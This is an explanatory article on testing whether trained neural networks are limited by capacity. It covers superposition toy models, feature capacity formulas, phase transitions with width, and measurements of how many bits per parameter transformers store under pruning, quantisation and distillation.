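# Testing whether a trained neural network is limited by its capacity: pruning, quantisation, width sweeps and distillation

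## What it means for a network to be limited by its capacity

A neural network's capacity is how much a network of its architecture can represent or store. Interpretability researchers often explain an unusual structure in a trained network by saying that the network had too little capacity for anything else.

*The Discrete Charm of the MLP* (Balogh, 2026) reports neurons that act like on-off switches in GPT-2 Small, a language model with 124 million parameters that OpenAI released in 2019. The model may use switches because it lacks the capacity to respond in smooth gradations, as a larger model might. Or switches may simply suit the job, in which case a larger model would have them too, or they may be the arrangement that training happened to reach. Balogh calls lack of capacity the most important alternative to his own interpretation and leaves the tests of it to future work. Such tests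 need a definition of capacity, and several are in use.

### Weights, loss and width

The weights of a network, also called its parameters, are the numbers it uses to multiply and shift its inputs to produce an output. Training adjusts the weights, and afterwards they stay fixed. The loss is a number that measures how badly the network does its task. A language model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word), and its loss is high when it gave a low probability to the token that came next. Training usually works by gradient descent, a long series of small changes to the weights, each in a direction that lowers the loss on a batch of examples.

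Units, or neurons, are arranged in layers, and the width of a layer is its number of units. Each neuron adds up its weighted inputs and passes the sum through a nonlinear function, such as the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Transformers, the architecture behind most current language models, have a second width that matters as much. It is the length of the residual stream, the vector that passes from layer to layer for each token. In GPT-2 Small this vector has 768 entries. Inside each layer, a block called the MLP (multilayer perceptron) expands the vector to 3,072 neurons and then maps their outputs back to 768 entries.

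One possible explanation for the switches is that 3,072 neurons are too few for anything smoother. Balogh's admittedly speculative explanation is that the 768 entries of the stream carry so many overlapping signals that a clean on or off survives the noise better than a graded value. A wider MLP would relieve the crowding among its neurons but not in the stream.

### Bits, parameters and dimensions

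Capacity can be measured in dimensions, parameters or bits. Dimensions are the independent directions available in a layer or in the residual stream, and their number is the width. Parameters are the weights. Bits measure information, either in the weights, where it persists, or in a layer's activations (the outputs of its units), where it lasts for one input. At 16 bits each, the weights of GPT-2 Small take up about two billion bits, which is the most they can store. How many bits per parameter training can fill has to be measured by experiment. The load is the information a task requires a network to store, divided by the information the network can store.

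The numbers of parameters, dimensions and bits can change independently. A standard transformer layer has roughly twelve times the square of the stream width in weights, so a network with 12 layers of width 768 and one with 48 layers of width 384 both have about 85 million parameters, excluding the tables that turn tokens into vectors and back. The second network has half as many dimensions. Rounding its weights from 16 bits to 4 removes three quarters of its bits without changing the number of parameters or dimensions.

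In a much smaller example, one kind of capacity is short while another is plentiful. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a layer with a single unit that has to carry two yes-or-no facts about the input, f₁ and f₂, each equal to 1 when the fact holds and 0 when it does not. The unit holds h = f₁ − f₂, and the next layer reads the first fact as ReLU(h) and the second as ReLU(−h). If only the first fact holds, h is 1; if only the second holds, h is −1; and both readings are right in either case. If both facts hold, h is 0, the same as when neither does, and both readings are wrong. When each fact holds independently with probability p, both hold with probability p², or once in 10,000 inputs at p = 0.01.

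The unit has only one dimension for two facts, but it has plenty of bits. A 16-bit number can take 65,536 values, and the two facts have only four possible combinations. Setting h = f₁ + 2f₂ would give each combination its own value, from 0 to 3. But the first fact would then be true at 1 and 3 and false at 0 and 2, and no single ReLU of h can pick out that pattern. So the unit can hold the information, but not in a form that a simple next layer can read.

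A layer can also have enough dimensions but too few bits. If two units represent two quantities with sixteen levels each, but each unit can only be on or off, the layer has a dimension for each quantity but holds only 2 of the 8 bits the task needs. More generally, Shi and colleagues consider a layer of m units whose values lie between −R and R and can be told apart only if they differ by at least δ. Such a layer distinguishes at most (1 + 2R/δ)^m states, which is m·log₂(1 + 2R/δ) bits. The width of a layer therefore limits its information only once δ is specified.

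A network can also be short of parameters alone. If a 768-entry stream kept a million properties of the text readable, a separate linear readout for each would take 768 million weights, six times as many as GPT-2 Small has in total. The survey lists seven quantities called capacity, most of them refinements of the count of dimensions, so saying only that a model "lacks capacity" leaves unclear which one is meant.

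The usual ways of shrinking or varying a network change different quantities. Pruning removes parameters from a trained network by setting some weights to zero or by removing whole units or layers. Removing units also reduces the network's dimensions. Post-training quantisation stores each weight of a trained network in fewer bits but keeps the number of weights the same. A width sweep trains otherwise identical networks at several widths, which changes both the dimensions and the number of parameters.

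Distillation differs from the other three methods because it changes only the training signal. It trains one network, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. Students are often small, but a student has the same capacity as any other network of its architecture.

### Features and the neurons that share them

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents internally, such as "this text is in French". *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) treats each feature as a direction in a layer's activation space. The layer's activations are then a sum of these directions, each scaled by how strongly its feature is present. The paper presents this as a well-supported hypothesis and acknowledges that "feature" is hard to define satisfactorily.

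Superposition means representing more features than there are dimensions by letting their directions overlap. The one-unit layer above is the smallest example. Overlap makes features interfere with one another, but rare features seldom occur together, so the damage can be small.

A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated features. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that fires for city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names. If a layer represents more features than it has neurons, some neurons have to be polysemantic. Elhage and colleagues proposed superposition as one explanation for the many polysemantic neurons that researchers had found.

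Polysemantic neurons do not show that a layer is short of capacity. Shi and colleagues describe a layer with two neurons and two features, which is exactly as much room as it needs. At first, each neuron represents one feature. Rotating the two feature directions by 45 degrees makes both neurons polysemantic, because each now responds to both features. Nothing has been lost, since the directions are still at right angles and rotating them back restores one neuron for each feature.

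### Full use, shortage and cause

Saying that a model ran out of room can mean that it uses all of its capacity, that more capacity would lower its loss, or that limited capacity caused a particular structure inside it. These claims are easy to confuse, and each needs its own evidence.

A network can use all of its neurons and weights without being too small for its task. In the rotated layer, every dimension is occupied and every neuron is active, yet a third neuron would add nothing. The same can happen in larger networks. An ordinary loss doesn't penalise the use of a weight, so gradient descent may spread a solution over far more weights than the task needs. A test that finds activity everywhere, or slight damage whichever part is removed, therefore doesn't show that the network is too small.

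A network is capacity-limited if it would do measurably better on its task with more capacity, with data and training quality held fixed. The direct test is to train a larger network and see whether the loss falls. If the larger network was also trained on more text or was easier to train, that difference could explain the improvement. The loss has to be measured on examples the network did not see in training, since a network can always use spare capacity to memorise the ones it did see.

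A shortage of capacity also does not show what caused a given structure in the network. Suppose that doubling the width of a language model lowers its loss. The gain might come entirely from rare names that the smaller model had no space for, while the switches in its last layer stay the same. Every structure in a capacity-limited network occurs together with the shortage, so the shortage cannot by itself explain why the network has one structure rather than another. To attribute a structure to the shortage, we need evidence that the structure changes when capacity changes, and that the change is not due to something else that varied at the same time.

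One common rival to the capacity explanation is that structure is optimisation-driven, meaning that it comes from the path that training took. A 2024 workshop paper, *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, shows that polysemantic neurons can arise by accident in layers with neurons to spare. Random starting weights put two unrelated features closest to the same neuron, and training then strengthens the link. If a layer has 4,096 neurons and 256 features to place, each of the 32,640 pairs of features has a 1 in 4,096 chance of starting out this way, so about eight pairs do on average. Training undoes some of these coincidences, and none of them is caused by a lack of neurons.

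Structure is data-driven if it reflects the statistics of the inputs. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) describes neurons that seem to mix several concepts when the inputs that activate them share a word form, such as "bank" in "river bank" and "savings bank". Scherlis and colleagues focus largely on how a network divides up scarce dimensions in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022), but they also allow that polysemantic neurons have other causes. Shi and colleagues report that nobody has measured how much each cause contributes in a real trained model.

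Limited capacity can also determine a network's structure while barely affecting its loss. In the one-unit example, the network uses the arrangement h = f₁ − f₂ only because it has one unit for two facts. At p = 0.01, the expected squared error, summed over both facts, is 2p², or 0.0002. A second unit would reduce this to zero, but most experiments would miss a gain that small. A flat loss curve is therefore weak evidence against a capacity-based explanation of structure.

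### What a network can represent and what training finds

An architecture has the capacity for a task if some setting of its weights would perform it. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes two ways theorists settle whether such a setting exists. They write down weights that work, which proves the capacity is sufficient, or they prove a lower bound, a size below which no weights can work. Neither method establishes whether gradient descent will find such weights.

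The best-studied example is Parity, the task of determining whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. Transformers can compute it in theory. One construction, by Chiang and Cholak, uses a position signal that depends on the input's length. *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (2026) remarks that such design choices are of no use in actual learning.

Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026), in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, trained four-layer transformers of width 256 on Parity and 18 other tasks, with inputs from 8 to 256 symbols long and up to 65,536 training examples. On longer Parity inputs, the networks failed to fit even their training examples. Lack of storage is very unlikely to have been the cause, because such a network has about three million weights if its layers have the usual proportions, and the largest training set had only 65,536 yes-or-no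 labels. Altabaa and colleagues conclude that the failure points to optimisation.

A plausible reason transformers struggle to learn Parity is its sensitivity to the input. Flipping any one symbol always flips the answer, whereas for Majority (are there more ones than zeros?) most flips change nothing. Hahn and Rofin showed in 2024 that this sensitivity carries over to the weights, so that any good setting sits in a narrow, isolated minimum of the loss, which gradient descent is likely to miss. The same transformers learned Majority without trouble. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) argues that a transformer with random initial weights almost surely has many inputs on which no single flip changes its output. Parity has no such inputs, so the paper concludes that it is unlearnable once the strings are long enough.

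Parity is an extreme case, but the gap also appears in other tasks. Altabaa and colleagues checked seven theories of what transformers can do against their experiments. Under one theory, which treats a transformer as a shallow circuit that can count and compare, 17 of the 19 tasks are easy, but the trained networks learned 8 of those 17. That theory gives only an upper bound, so "easy" means "not ruled out". Across the theories, though, predictions that a task is hard were much more accurate than predictions that it is easy. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) similarly reports that transformers can express the application of several functions in a row surprisingly easily, but that gradient methods have repeatedly struggled to learn it.

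Training also determines which of the solutions within a network's capacity it learns. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim in which 50 neurons had to compute a simple function of each of 100 rarely active features. With the ordinary squared error as the loss, the network computed the function for half the features and ignored the rest. When the experimenters raised the error to a higher power, which penalises large errors more heavily, the network spread its neurons over all 100 features, although its capacity was unchanged by any of the three counts.

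Every test of a capacity-based explanation on a trained network reflects both what the architecture can represent and what training found. If a narrow network has a higher loss than a wide one, it may have no equally good setting of its weights, or training may have missed one. If a large network still works after pruning removes most of its weights, the remaining weights are enough to represent the solution, though training a network of that size from scratch might never have found it. Distillation can sometimes separate these two factors. If a student that learned from a teacher does better than an identical network that learned from the data alone, the architecture could represent the better solution, and ordinary training failed to find it.

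## What theory predicts when features outnumber dimensions

Nobody has a complete list of the features in a real network, so researchers first studied what happens when features outnumber dimensions in small networks whose features they chose themselves. Most of the theory starts from one such network, the toy model of Elhage and colleagues, where a layer's capacity is its number of dimensions. The model predicts which features a layer represents when it has too few dimensions for all of them, and what should change when the layer gets wider.

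### The toy model

Each input x is a list of n numbers, one per feature. A feature is zero with probability S, called its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network multiplies the input by a matrix W to get a shorter vector h = Wx with m entries. It reconstructs the input as ReLU(Wᵀh + b), where b is a list of adjustable offsets called biases. Column i of W is the direction of feature i in the m-dimensional space. The loss is the sum of the squared errors of all features, each weighted by an importance that the experimenters assign.

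When a network with two dimensions is trained on five features of unequal importance, it represents more of them as they become sparser. If the features are rarely zero, the network gives the two most important ones a dimension each and drops the other three. At 80% sparsity, it represents four features as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it represents all five, arranged as a pentagon. The same network without the ReLU never represents more features than it has dimensions, regardless of sparsity. Elhage and colleagues saw the same progression with 20 features in 5 dimensions and with 80 features in 20.

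### Why sparsity makes overlap worthwhile

Dropping a feature causes an error whenever that feature is active. Keeping it in a direction that overlaps with other features causes interference, because activating one feature also changes the readouts of the features it overlaps with. Without a ReLU, this happens even when only one feature is active. In that case, making features rarer reduces the average error from dropping and from overlap in the same proportion, and overlap never gives a lower average error than dropping.

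The ReLU can remove some interference. In the one-unit layer that holds h = f₁ − f₂, the two directions are opposite, so the interference is negative and the ReLU removes it unless both facts hold at once. A slightly negative bias lets the ReLU remove small positive interference too, but it also weakens the real signal.

In the same layer, sharing the unit between two facts gives a squared error of 2p², where p is the probability of each fact. Giving the unit to one fact and always guessing p for the other gives p(1 − p). Sharing has the lower error whenever p is below one third, and at p = 0.01 its error is about a fiftieth as large. This gain depends on the nonlinear readout. Shi and colleagues show that the best linear readout of the same unit recovers only half of the variance of each fact, no matter how rare the facts are.

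Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) generalise the argument in *Emergent Phases of Superposition*. They start with m features that each have their own dimension and add one more, pointing opposite to an existing one. The gain is proportional to p and the added error to p², so for rare, independent features an arrangement without overlap is never the best. In this model, superposition is worthwhile as soon as features outnumber dimensions by one, so we could learn little about how severe the shortage of dimensions is from finding superposition in a layer.

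### A feature's share of the dimensions

*Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* measures how much of a dimension each feature gets. If wᵢ is the direction of feature i, its capacity is

Cᵢ = |wᵢ|⁴ / Σⱼ (wᵢ · wⱼ)²

The numerator is the square of the feature's squared length, and the denominator is the sum of the feature's squared dot products with all features, including itself. The ratio is 1 if the feature is at right angles to every other feature and smaller if the feature overlaps with any of them. A feature with no direction counts as 0. Elhage and colleagues had defined the same quantity and called it feature dimensionality.

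Three features can be represented by unit vectors in a plane, 120 degrees apart. Each vector's dot product is 1 with itself and −1/2 with each of the other two. The denominator, which is the sum of the squared dot products, is 1 + 1/4 + 1/4 = 3/2, so each feature has a capacity of 2/3. The three capacities add up to 2, the number of dimensions in a plane. For two opposite unit vectors on a line, the dot products are 1 and −1. The denominator is 2, so each feature has a capacity of 1/2 and the total is 1, the dimension of a line.

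The sum of Cᵢ over all N features can never exceed the number of dimensions D. Each feature i has a list of its dot products with all N features. Since the feature directions lie in D dimensions, the N lists span a subspace of at most D dimensions. Cᵢ is the squared cosine of the angle between list i and the i-th coordinate axis. Because list i lies in the subspace, Cᵢ is at most the squared length of the projection onto the subspace of a unit vector along that axis. Over all N axes, these squared lengths add up to the dimension of the subspace, which is at most D.

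The total capacity can be less than D. Two unit directions 60 degrees apart in a plane have a capacity of 1/(1 + 1/4) = 0.8 each, or 1.6 together, because they are not spread evenly across the plane. A total equal to D does not show a shortage of dimensions either, since two features at right angles in a plane also total 2.

The capacity measure depends only on the geometry of the feature directions, but the error caused by a given overlap also depends on which features occur together. With the three directions at 120 degrees, a ReLU readout is exact when only one feature is active. If all three are equally active, their directions cancel, h is zero, and no decoder can distinguish this input from one with no active features. Each feature's capacity is 2/3 in both cases.

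### The allocation rule

When a layer has D dimensions to divide among more than D features, the best division depends on each feature's marginal value, which is the drop in loss from giving that feature slightly more capacity. At the optimum, all partly represented features have the same marginal value, because otherwise moving a little capacity from a feature with a lower value to one with a higher value would reduce the loss. A feature gets a full dimension if its marginal value is still at least this high when it has a dimension to itself, and it gets no capacity if its marginal value is no higher than this when it has none.

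Sharing also requires diminishing returns, meaning that each additional fraction of a dimension a feature gets is worth less than the one before. With increasing returns, giving a whole dimension to one feature is always better than splitting it between two, so every feature gets either a full dimension or none.

Scherlis and colleagues exactly solve the case of a network that has to output a weighted sum of squared features, Σ vᵢxᵢ², using D neurons that each square a weighted sum of the inputs. The weight vᵢ is the feature's importance. Whether giving a feature more capacity has diminishing returns depends on the feature's kurtosis k, which is its average fourth power after scaling it to mean 0 and variance 1. Rarely active features have a high kurtosis, and sharing neurons between features helps only if k is above 3. If a feature is active with probability p and, when active, is uniformly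 distributed over a range centred on 0, then k is 9/(5p), so sharing helps only if p < 0.6.

### What one more dimension should change

Suppose k = 5, which corresponds to features that are active 36% of the time. The solution then simplifies to Cᵢ = 2vᵢ/λ − 1, with results below 0 raised to 0 and results above 1 lowered to 1. The number λ takes whatever value makes the capacities add up to D. For five features with importances 4, 3, 3, 2 and 1, the formula gives these capacities and losses:

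| Dimensions | v = 4 | v = 3 | v = 3 | v = 2 | v = 1 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 44 |
| 3 | 1 | 7/8 | 7/8 | 1/4 | 0 | 18.4 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The row for three dimensions illustrates the rule. The marginal value in this example is 8v²/(1 + C)², which is 20.5 for each of the three features that share dimensions, 32 for the one that has a full dimension, and 8 for the one that has none.

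Adding a third dimension leaves the most important feature unchanged, moves the two half-represented features closer to a full dimension each, and begins to represent the next most important feature. No feature loses capacity. This is true in general for the quadratic model with diminishing returns, because the marginal value of giving a feature more capacity depends only on how much capacity it already has. More dimensions lower the common marginal value, so every feature gets at least as much capacity as before. With increasing returns, the new dimension would go entirely to the most important feature not yet represented.

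A layer can be limited by its capacity even without superposition. At four dimensions, the features no longer overlap, but a fifth dimension would remove the remaining loss.

The effect of extra width on overlap also differs between models. Elhage and colleagues trained their original toy model on 400 equally important features with 30 dimensions. They report that, as long as features far outnumber dimensions, doubling the dimensions doubles the number of features learned. The average share of a dimension per learned feature stays the same, so the features remain as crowded as before. Over a wide range of sparsities this share is 1/2, because the features form opposite pairs. In the quadratic model, N equally important features with k above 3 each have D/N of a dimension, so an extra dimension slightly increases every feature's share. Overlap that persists in a wider network would therefore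 count against a shortage of dimensions under the quadratic model but not under the original one.

### From partial to full representation

Guo and colleagues studied the original toy model at a larger scale, with 10,000 equally important features of which 50 are active on average. In narrow networks, the features split into two groups, one with directions of appreciable length and the other with directions of length close to zero. The limited width determines how many features the network drops. Because the features are statistically identical, chance during training presumably determines which ones.

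As the width grows, the model represents more features until it represents all of them. Guo and colleagues call this a continuous phase transition from partial to full representation. Superposition is present on both sides of the transition, because the model always represents more features than it has dimensions. The ratio of represented features to dimensions peaks near the transition.

The transition depends on which of two errors is larger. Dropping a feature adds an error proportional to how often the feature is active, regardless of width. Keeping it exposes its readout to noise from the other active features. Random directions in m dimensions have an average squared dot product of about 1/m, so with E active features the noise variance is proportional to E/m. With n features in total, the two errors become comparable at a critical width of about E·ln(n/E), up to a constant factor.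 For 50 active features out of 10,000, that is roughly 265 dimensions, or about five times the number of features active at once.

Well below the critical width, the loss comes mostly from missing features, grows in proportion to E and hardly depends on width. Well above it, the loss comes mostly from noise, grows roughly with the square of E and falls in inverse proportion to the width.

This makes it hard to test for a shortage by widening the network. Loss changes least with width when the network is missing most of its features, so a flat stretch of the curve could indicate a severe shortage. Loss falls steadily with width once every feature has a direction, so an improvement does not necessarily mean that the wider network represents anything new. Under the loss-based definition, the network is capacity-limited in both cases.

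When some features are active more often than others, the network represents the most frequent ones first. Representing every feature then requires more width than if all were equally frequent, but the overall loss is lower because frequent features occupy more of the space. The toy model and the allocation rule both predict that extra width will benefit rare or unimportant features first, because the others have already been allocated capacity.

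### Known features and near-optimal training

These results concern networks whose features the experimenters know. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) notes that superposition can be measured exactly in the toy model but not in real networks, where the true features are unknown. To apply the capacity formula to a language model, researchers must first estimate the feature directions. If they miss a feature, its term disappears from the denominator, and the formula overstates the capacity of the features that overlap with it.

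Such estimates are hard to check. A common tool for this is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large set. Shi and colleagues cite experiments in which sparse autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several evaluations.

Most of the theory also assumes that features occur independently, but words and topics in a text often occur together. In the toy model, features that always occur together tend to end up at right angles. If there are too few dimensions for that, they lie side by side or merge into a single direction. Correlation alone could therefore make a layer represent fewer separate features than the formulas predict.

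The allocation rule also assumes that training finds the best weights, or nearly so. Elhage and colleagues tested this with five equally important features in two dimensions. Once they made one feature about 2.5 times rarer than the rest, the best arrangement changed from a pentagon to two opposite pairs, with the rare feature dropped. Gradient descent did not move easily between these arrangements and often ended in the worse one. To get clean results, they trained each network several times and kept the one with the lowest loss, whereas a large language model usually gets only one full training run.

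### From storing features to computing with them

The most important limitation is that the toy network only has to reproduce its input, whereas the layers of a language model have to compute new features from old ones. For example, a layer that stores "the text is in French" and "the text is a question" does not yet have their logical AND, "the text is a question in French".

A network can store many more features than it can compute. Adler and Shavit proved in 2024 that, if only a few features are active at once, the number of features a layer can store grows exponentially with its width. They also proved a limit for architectures that can compute any list of ANDs of input pairs, given the right weights. With a fixed number of layers and bits per weight, the upper bound on the number of ANDs grows slightly more slowly than the square of the width. Doubling the width therefore roughly squares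 the number of features a layer can store, but at most about quadruples the number of ANDs the network can compute.

The square appears because the limit comes from the weights, whose number grows with the square of the width. Capacity for this kind of computation depends on the number of parameters and the bits in each, so a layer may have enough dimensions to represent a feature but too few parameters to compute it. The limit applies to architectures that must handle every task in the family. Shi and colleagues stress that a single fixed function can need far less capacity.

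Proofs that a network of a given size can compute with features in superposition use hand-written weights, which training may not find. Hänni and colleagues constructed a single layer that makes the AND of every pair of d inputs readable, and whose width grows as the eighth power of log d. For a million inputs, (log d)^8 is about 25 billion, so the formula gives no useful estimate for networks of practical size.

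Evidence from trained networks is mixed. In 2025, Braun and colleagues trained a network with 50 neurons to apply a ReLU to each of 100 sparse features. It did better than a network that handles 50 features perfectly and ignores the rest, which they took as evidence that it computed more functions than it had neurons. In 2026, Bhagat and colleagues found that the network's fixed input encoding had added a linear mixture of the features to the target, and that the advantage disappeared once they removed this mixture. Their curves come from single runs, and the full mechanism is unresolved.

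The network of Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim ignored half its features when trained with squared error, but shared the computation among its neurons when trained with the fourth power of the error. Each feature then used 5 to 7 of the 50 neurons, and each neuron served 10 to 12 features. In the toy model, by contrast, squared error readily leads to sharing. A loss that produces superposition in a storage task can therefore fail to produce it in a computation task with the same shortage of neurons.

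A computed feature found in a trained network may not be a result of training. Hänni and colleagues showed that suitable random layers already make all pairwise ANDs readable, with an error that shrinks as the layer gets wider. To show that a model relies on such a feature, researchers have to change the feature and check whether the model's output changes too.

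## Measuring how many bits a network can store

The toy-model results measure capacity in dimensions, and applying them to a language model requires a list of its features. Measuring capacity in bits doesn't require this list if researchers generate the training data themselves, because they then know exactly how much information it contains.

A network with W weights of b bits each has at most 2^(bW) possible settings. Suppose it has to memorise K independent facts, each with V equally likely answers. There are V^K possible sets of facts, and each set needs its own setting of the weights. So 2^(bW) must be at least V^K, which means bW must be at least K·log₂V. *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) uses this argument to prove a lower bound on the size of a network that stores facts. With 16-bit weights, a network can store at most 16 bits of facts per parameter.

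The facts have to be random. A designer who knew the dataset in advance could build it into the architecture, leaving the weights nothing to store. Random facts also have no regularities, so a network can predict them only by storing them.

### From predictions to bits

Researchers measure storage by how much better a network predicts its training data than a random guess would. A token drawn uniformly at random from 2,048 possibilities carries 11 bits. If the trained network gives the right token a probability of 1/2, one bit is missing, so it has stored the other 10. In general, it has stored 11 + log₂p bits, where p is the probability it gives to the right token. Researchers add this up over every token in the dataset to get the total.

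The experimenters then train the same architecture on larger and larger datasets. A network stores a small dataset completely, so at first the total number of bits stored equals the information in the data. Eventually the total stops growing. Its maximum, divided by the number of parameters, is the network's capacity in bits per parameter. Gradient descent may miss better settings of the weights, so this figure is a lower bound on what the architecture could store.

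### Two bits per parameter

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained networks on biographies of up to 10 million invented people. They gave each person a random name, birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and gender, and used templates to turn these into English sentences. The networks used the GPT-2 design and had 1 million to 500 million parameters. Allen-Zhu and Li counted only the bits in the names and attributes, because the wording of the sentences is not knowledge about the people.

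An exposure is one presentation of a person's facts during training. After 1,000 exposures, the best networks stored slightly more than 2 bits per parameter, and none stored more than 2.3. Networks whose dataset held at most 1.8 bits per parameter learned nearly all of it. After 100 exposures, the peak was about 1 bit per parameter. A network that stores 1 bit per parameter may therefore be able to store another with more training.

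The architecture made little difference after 1,000 exposures. Networks without MLP layers stored as much per parameter as the others, so attention layers, which move information between tokens, can store facts too. Allen-Zhu and Li also tested networks that split each MLP into 32 parts and send each token through only one of them. Each token used about 9% of the weights, but capacity per parameter fell only by a factor of 1.3. The ceiling in bits applies to the whole network and gives little evidence about whether one MLP has too few neurons.

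A network may store bits that it cannot use to answer questions. Allen-Zhu and Li trained their networks further on questions about half of the people, then tested them on questions about the other half. The networks answered almost as accurately as they completed the original biographies. But networks trained on only one fixed biography per person could answer almost no questions, although they stored nearly as many bits.

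Irrelevant data can also reduce how much useful information a network stores, without using up much capacity. In one experiment, seven eighths of the training text described people from a pool of 100 million, most of whom appeared at most once. After 100 exposures to the useful biographies, the network had stored about one twentieth as much about them as a network trained without the irrelevant text. Putting a marker at the start of each useful biography reduced the gap to a factor of 2. With the marker and 300 exposures, the network stored as much as one given 100 exposures without the irrelevant text. The marker did not increase the network's capacity, so a lack of capacity cannot explain most of the original shortfall.

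### Rounding the weights of a full network

Allen-Zhu and Li then rounded the weights of their trained networks. Rounding from 16 bits to 8 had a negligible effect on capacity, even for networks at the peak of 2 bits stored per parameter, but rounding to 4 bits reduced the peak to 0.7.

A network at the measured ceiling of 2 bits of facts per weight fills only a quarter of each 8-bit weight. It can therefore be full and still tolerate rounding to 8 bits, so this tolerance is not evidence of spare capacity. Rounding to 4 bits does damage the network, even though 4 bits are enough to hold 2, because it disturbs the particular arrangement of weights that training found.

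Allen-Zhu and Li suggested that networks might need to train at low precision to work well at 4 bits. *Linger and Lose* (Paudel and Sheshappanavar, 2026) tested this with biographies containing 2.25 bits of information per network parameter. It trained networks at several precisions, down to ternary weights, which can only be −1, 0 or 1 and hold at most 1.58 bits each. The table shows how much information each low-precision network stored, as a share of what a 16-bit network stored.

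| Weights | 2.5M parameters | 10M | 25M | 50M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.75 |
| 4-bit | 0.89 | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| 3-bit | 0.66 | 0.47 | 0.32 | 0.50 |
| Ternary | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.06 |

Measurements during training showed that the 25M and 50M networks in the ternary row first stored much more and then lost most of it. The loss depended on the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. When Paudel and Sheshappanavar held 25M networks at rates between 1 and 2 × 10⁻⁴, all eight runs collapsed. A shortage of bits would instead have reduced storage by the same share at every size, because the data grew in proportion to the parameters.

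Keeping the learning rate high until the last tenth of training increased the ternary networks' storage by a factor of 2.7 at 25M parameters and 4.3 at 50M. Both then stored about a quarter as much as the 16-bit networks. The proportional shortfall no longer grew with network size, which is what a limit on bits per weight would produce, though it doesn't prove that one exists. The part of the original shortfall that the longer high-rate phase removed was due to optimisation.

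Rounding after training did worse. Below 4 bits, the methods that Paudel and Sheshappanavar tried preserved no measurable capacity.

### Random strings and double descent

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2-style networks on random strings instead of language. Each string had 64 tokens, each drawn at random from 2,048 possibilities, so it carried 704 bits. The networks had 100,000 to 20 million parameters and trained for a million steps, with 2,048 strings in each step. Storage levelled off at about 3.64 bits per parameter. Training in 32-bit instead of 16-bit precision raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so most of the additional bits in the weights stored no data.

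Morris and colleagues also trained networks on ordinary web text and measured the loss on text outside the training set (the test loss). As they enlarged the training set, the test loss rose at first, then began to fall when the data contained more bits than the network could store. This pattern is called double descent. They suggest that a network that can no longer memorise every example has to share information between examples, and so learns general patterns.

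The timing of double descent is good evidence that the ratio of data to capacity matters, because they had measured capacity separately on random strings. It is weaker evidence for their explanation, because they also saw double descent on random strings, which have no general patterns to learn. No network can beat a uniform guess on unseen random strings, so the test loss there can fall only because the network makes fewer confident mistakes.

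### Why the constants differ

A later measurement was also close to 2 bits per parameter. In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) trained single-layer transformers on random facts of the form (Paris, capital_of, France). For each dataset, they searched for the narrowest network that recalled every fact. On the six largest datasets, which had 1,560 to 49,920 facts, these networks stored 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter.

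Longer training is one possible reason Morris and colleagues measured more bits per parameter than Allen-Zhu and Li. About 35,000 strings fill a network of 7 million parameters, and a million training steps would expose it to each string almost 60,000 times. But Basareh and colleagues allowed up to 40,000 exposures and still found about 2 bits per parameter, so training time is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

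The definitions also differ. Basareh and colleagues counted a dataset only if the network recalled all of it. Morris and colleagues gave partial credit for every improvement over a blind guess, and took the highest total from any dataset, including ones too large to memorise fully. This more generous criterion should give a higher number. The data may also matter, because the biography networks had to learn English sentences whose wording did not count towards the total. Because the studies differ in all of these respects at once, it is hard to say how much each contributes.

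The constant also depends on which parameters one counts. Allen-Zhu and Li left out the vectors for tokens that never occur in their biographies, which reduces GPT-2 Small from 124 million parameters to 88 million. At that size, counting every parameter would lower 2 bits per parameter to 1.4. In the largest network of Basareh and colleagues, the table with one vector per name or relation made up 99% of the parameters. Leaving the table out of the count would make the network appear to store 152 bits per parameter, far more than a weight can hold.

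The growing table also qualifies Basareh and colleagues' main claim, that the number of facts a transformer can memorise grows exponentially with its width (here the length of the residual stream). The required width rose only from about 3 to 19 while the number of facts grew a thousandfold, but the table grew too. When they fixed the number of facts at 9,216, a dataset with 9,216 names and one relation needed a width of 6, and one with 96 names and 96 relations needed 45. Although their widths differed more than sevenfold, these two networks stored similar amounts of information per parameter, about 2.2 and 1.8 bits, counting all parameters.

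### A worked example of load

The biography recipe makes it possible to calculate a load. There are 12 × 28 × 200 birth dates, 200 cities, 300 universities, 100 majors, 263 employers and 2 genders. The attributes of one person therefore carry

log₂(12 × 28 × 200 × 200 × 300 × 100 × 263 × 2) ≈ 47.6 bits.

The network also has to learn which names occur. There are 160 million possible names, so with 100,000 people this adds log₂(160,000,000 / 100,000) ≈ 10.6 bits per person. The total is then 58.2 bits per person, or about 5.8 million bits for all 100,000 people.

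At 2 bits per parameter, a network with 3 million parameters can store 6 million bits, so its load is 5.8/6, or 0.97. A network with 10 million parameters can store 20 million bits and has a load of 0.29. The other constants give different loads for the same data:

| Constant used | Load at 3M parameters | Load at 10M parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 2 bits (biographies, 1,000 exposures) | 0.97 | 0.29 |
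| 1 bit (biographies, 100 exposures) | 1.94 | 0.58 |
| 3.64 bits (random strings) | 0.53 | 0.16 |
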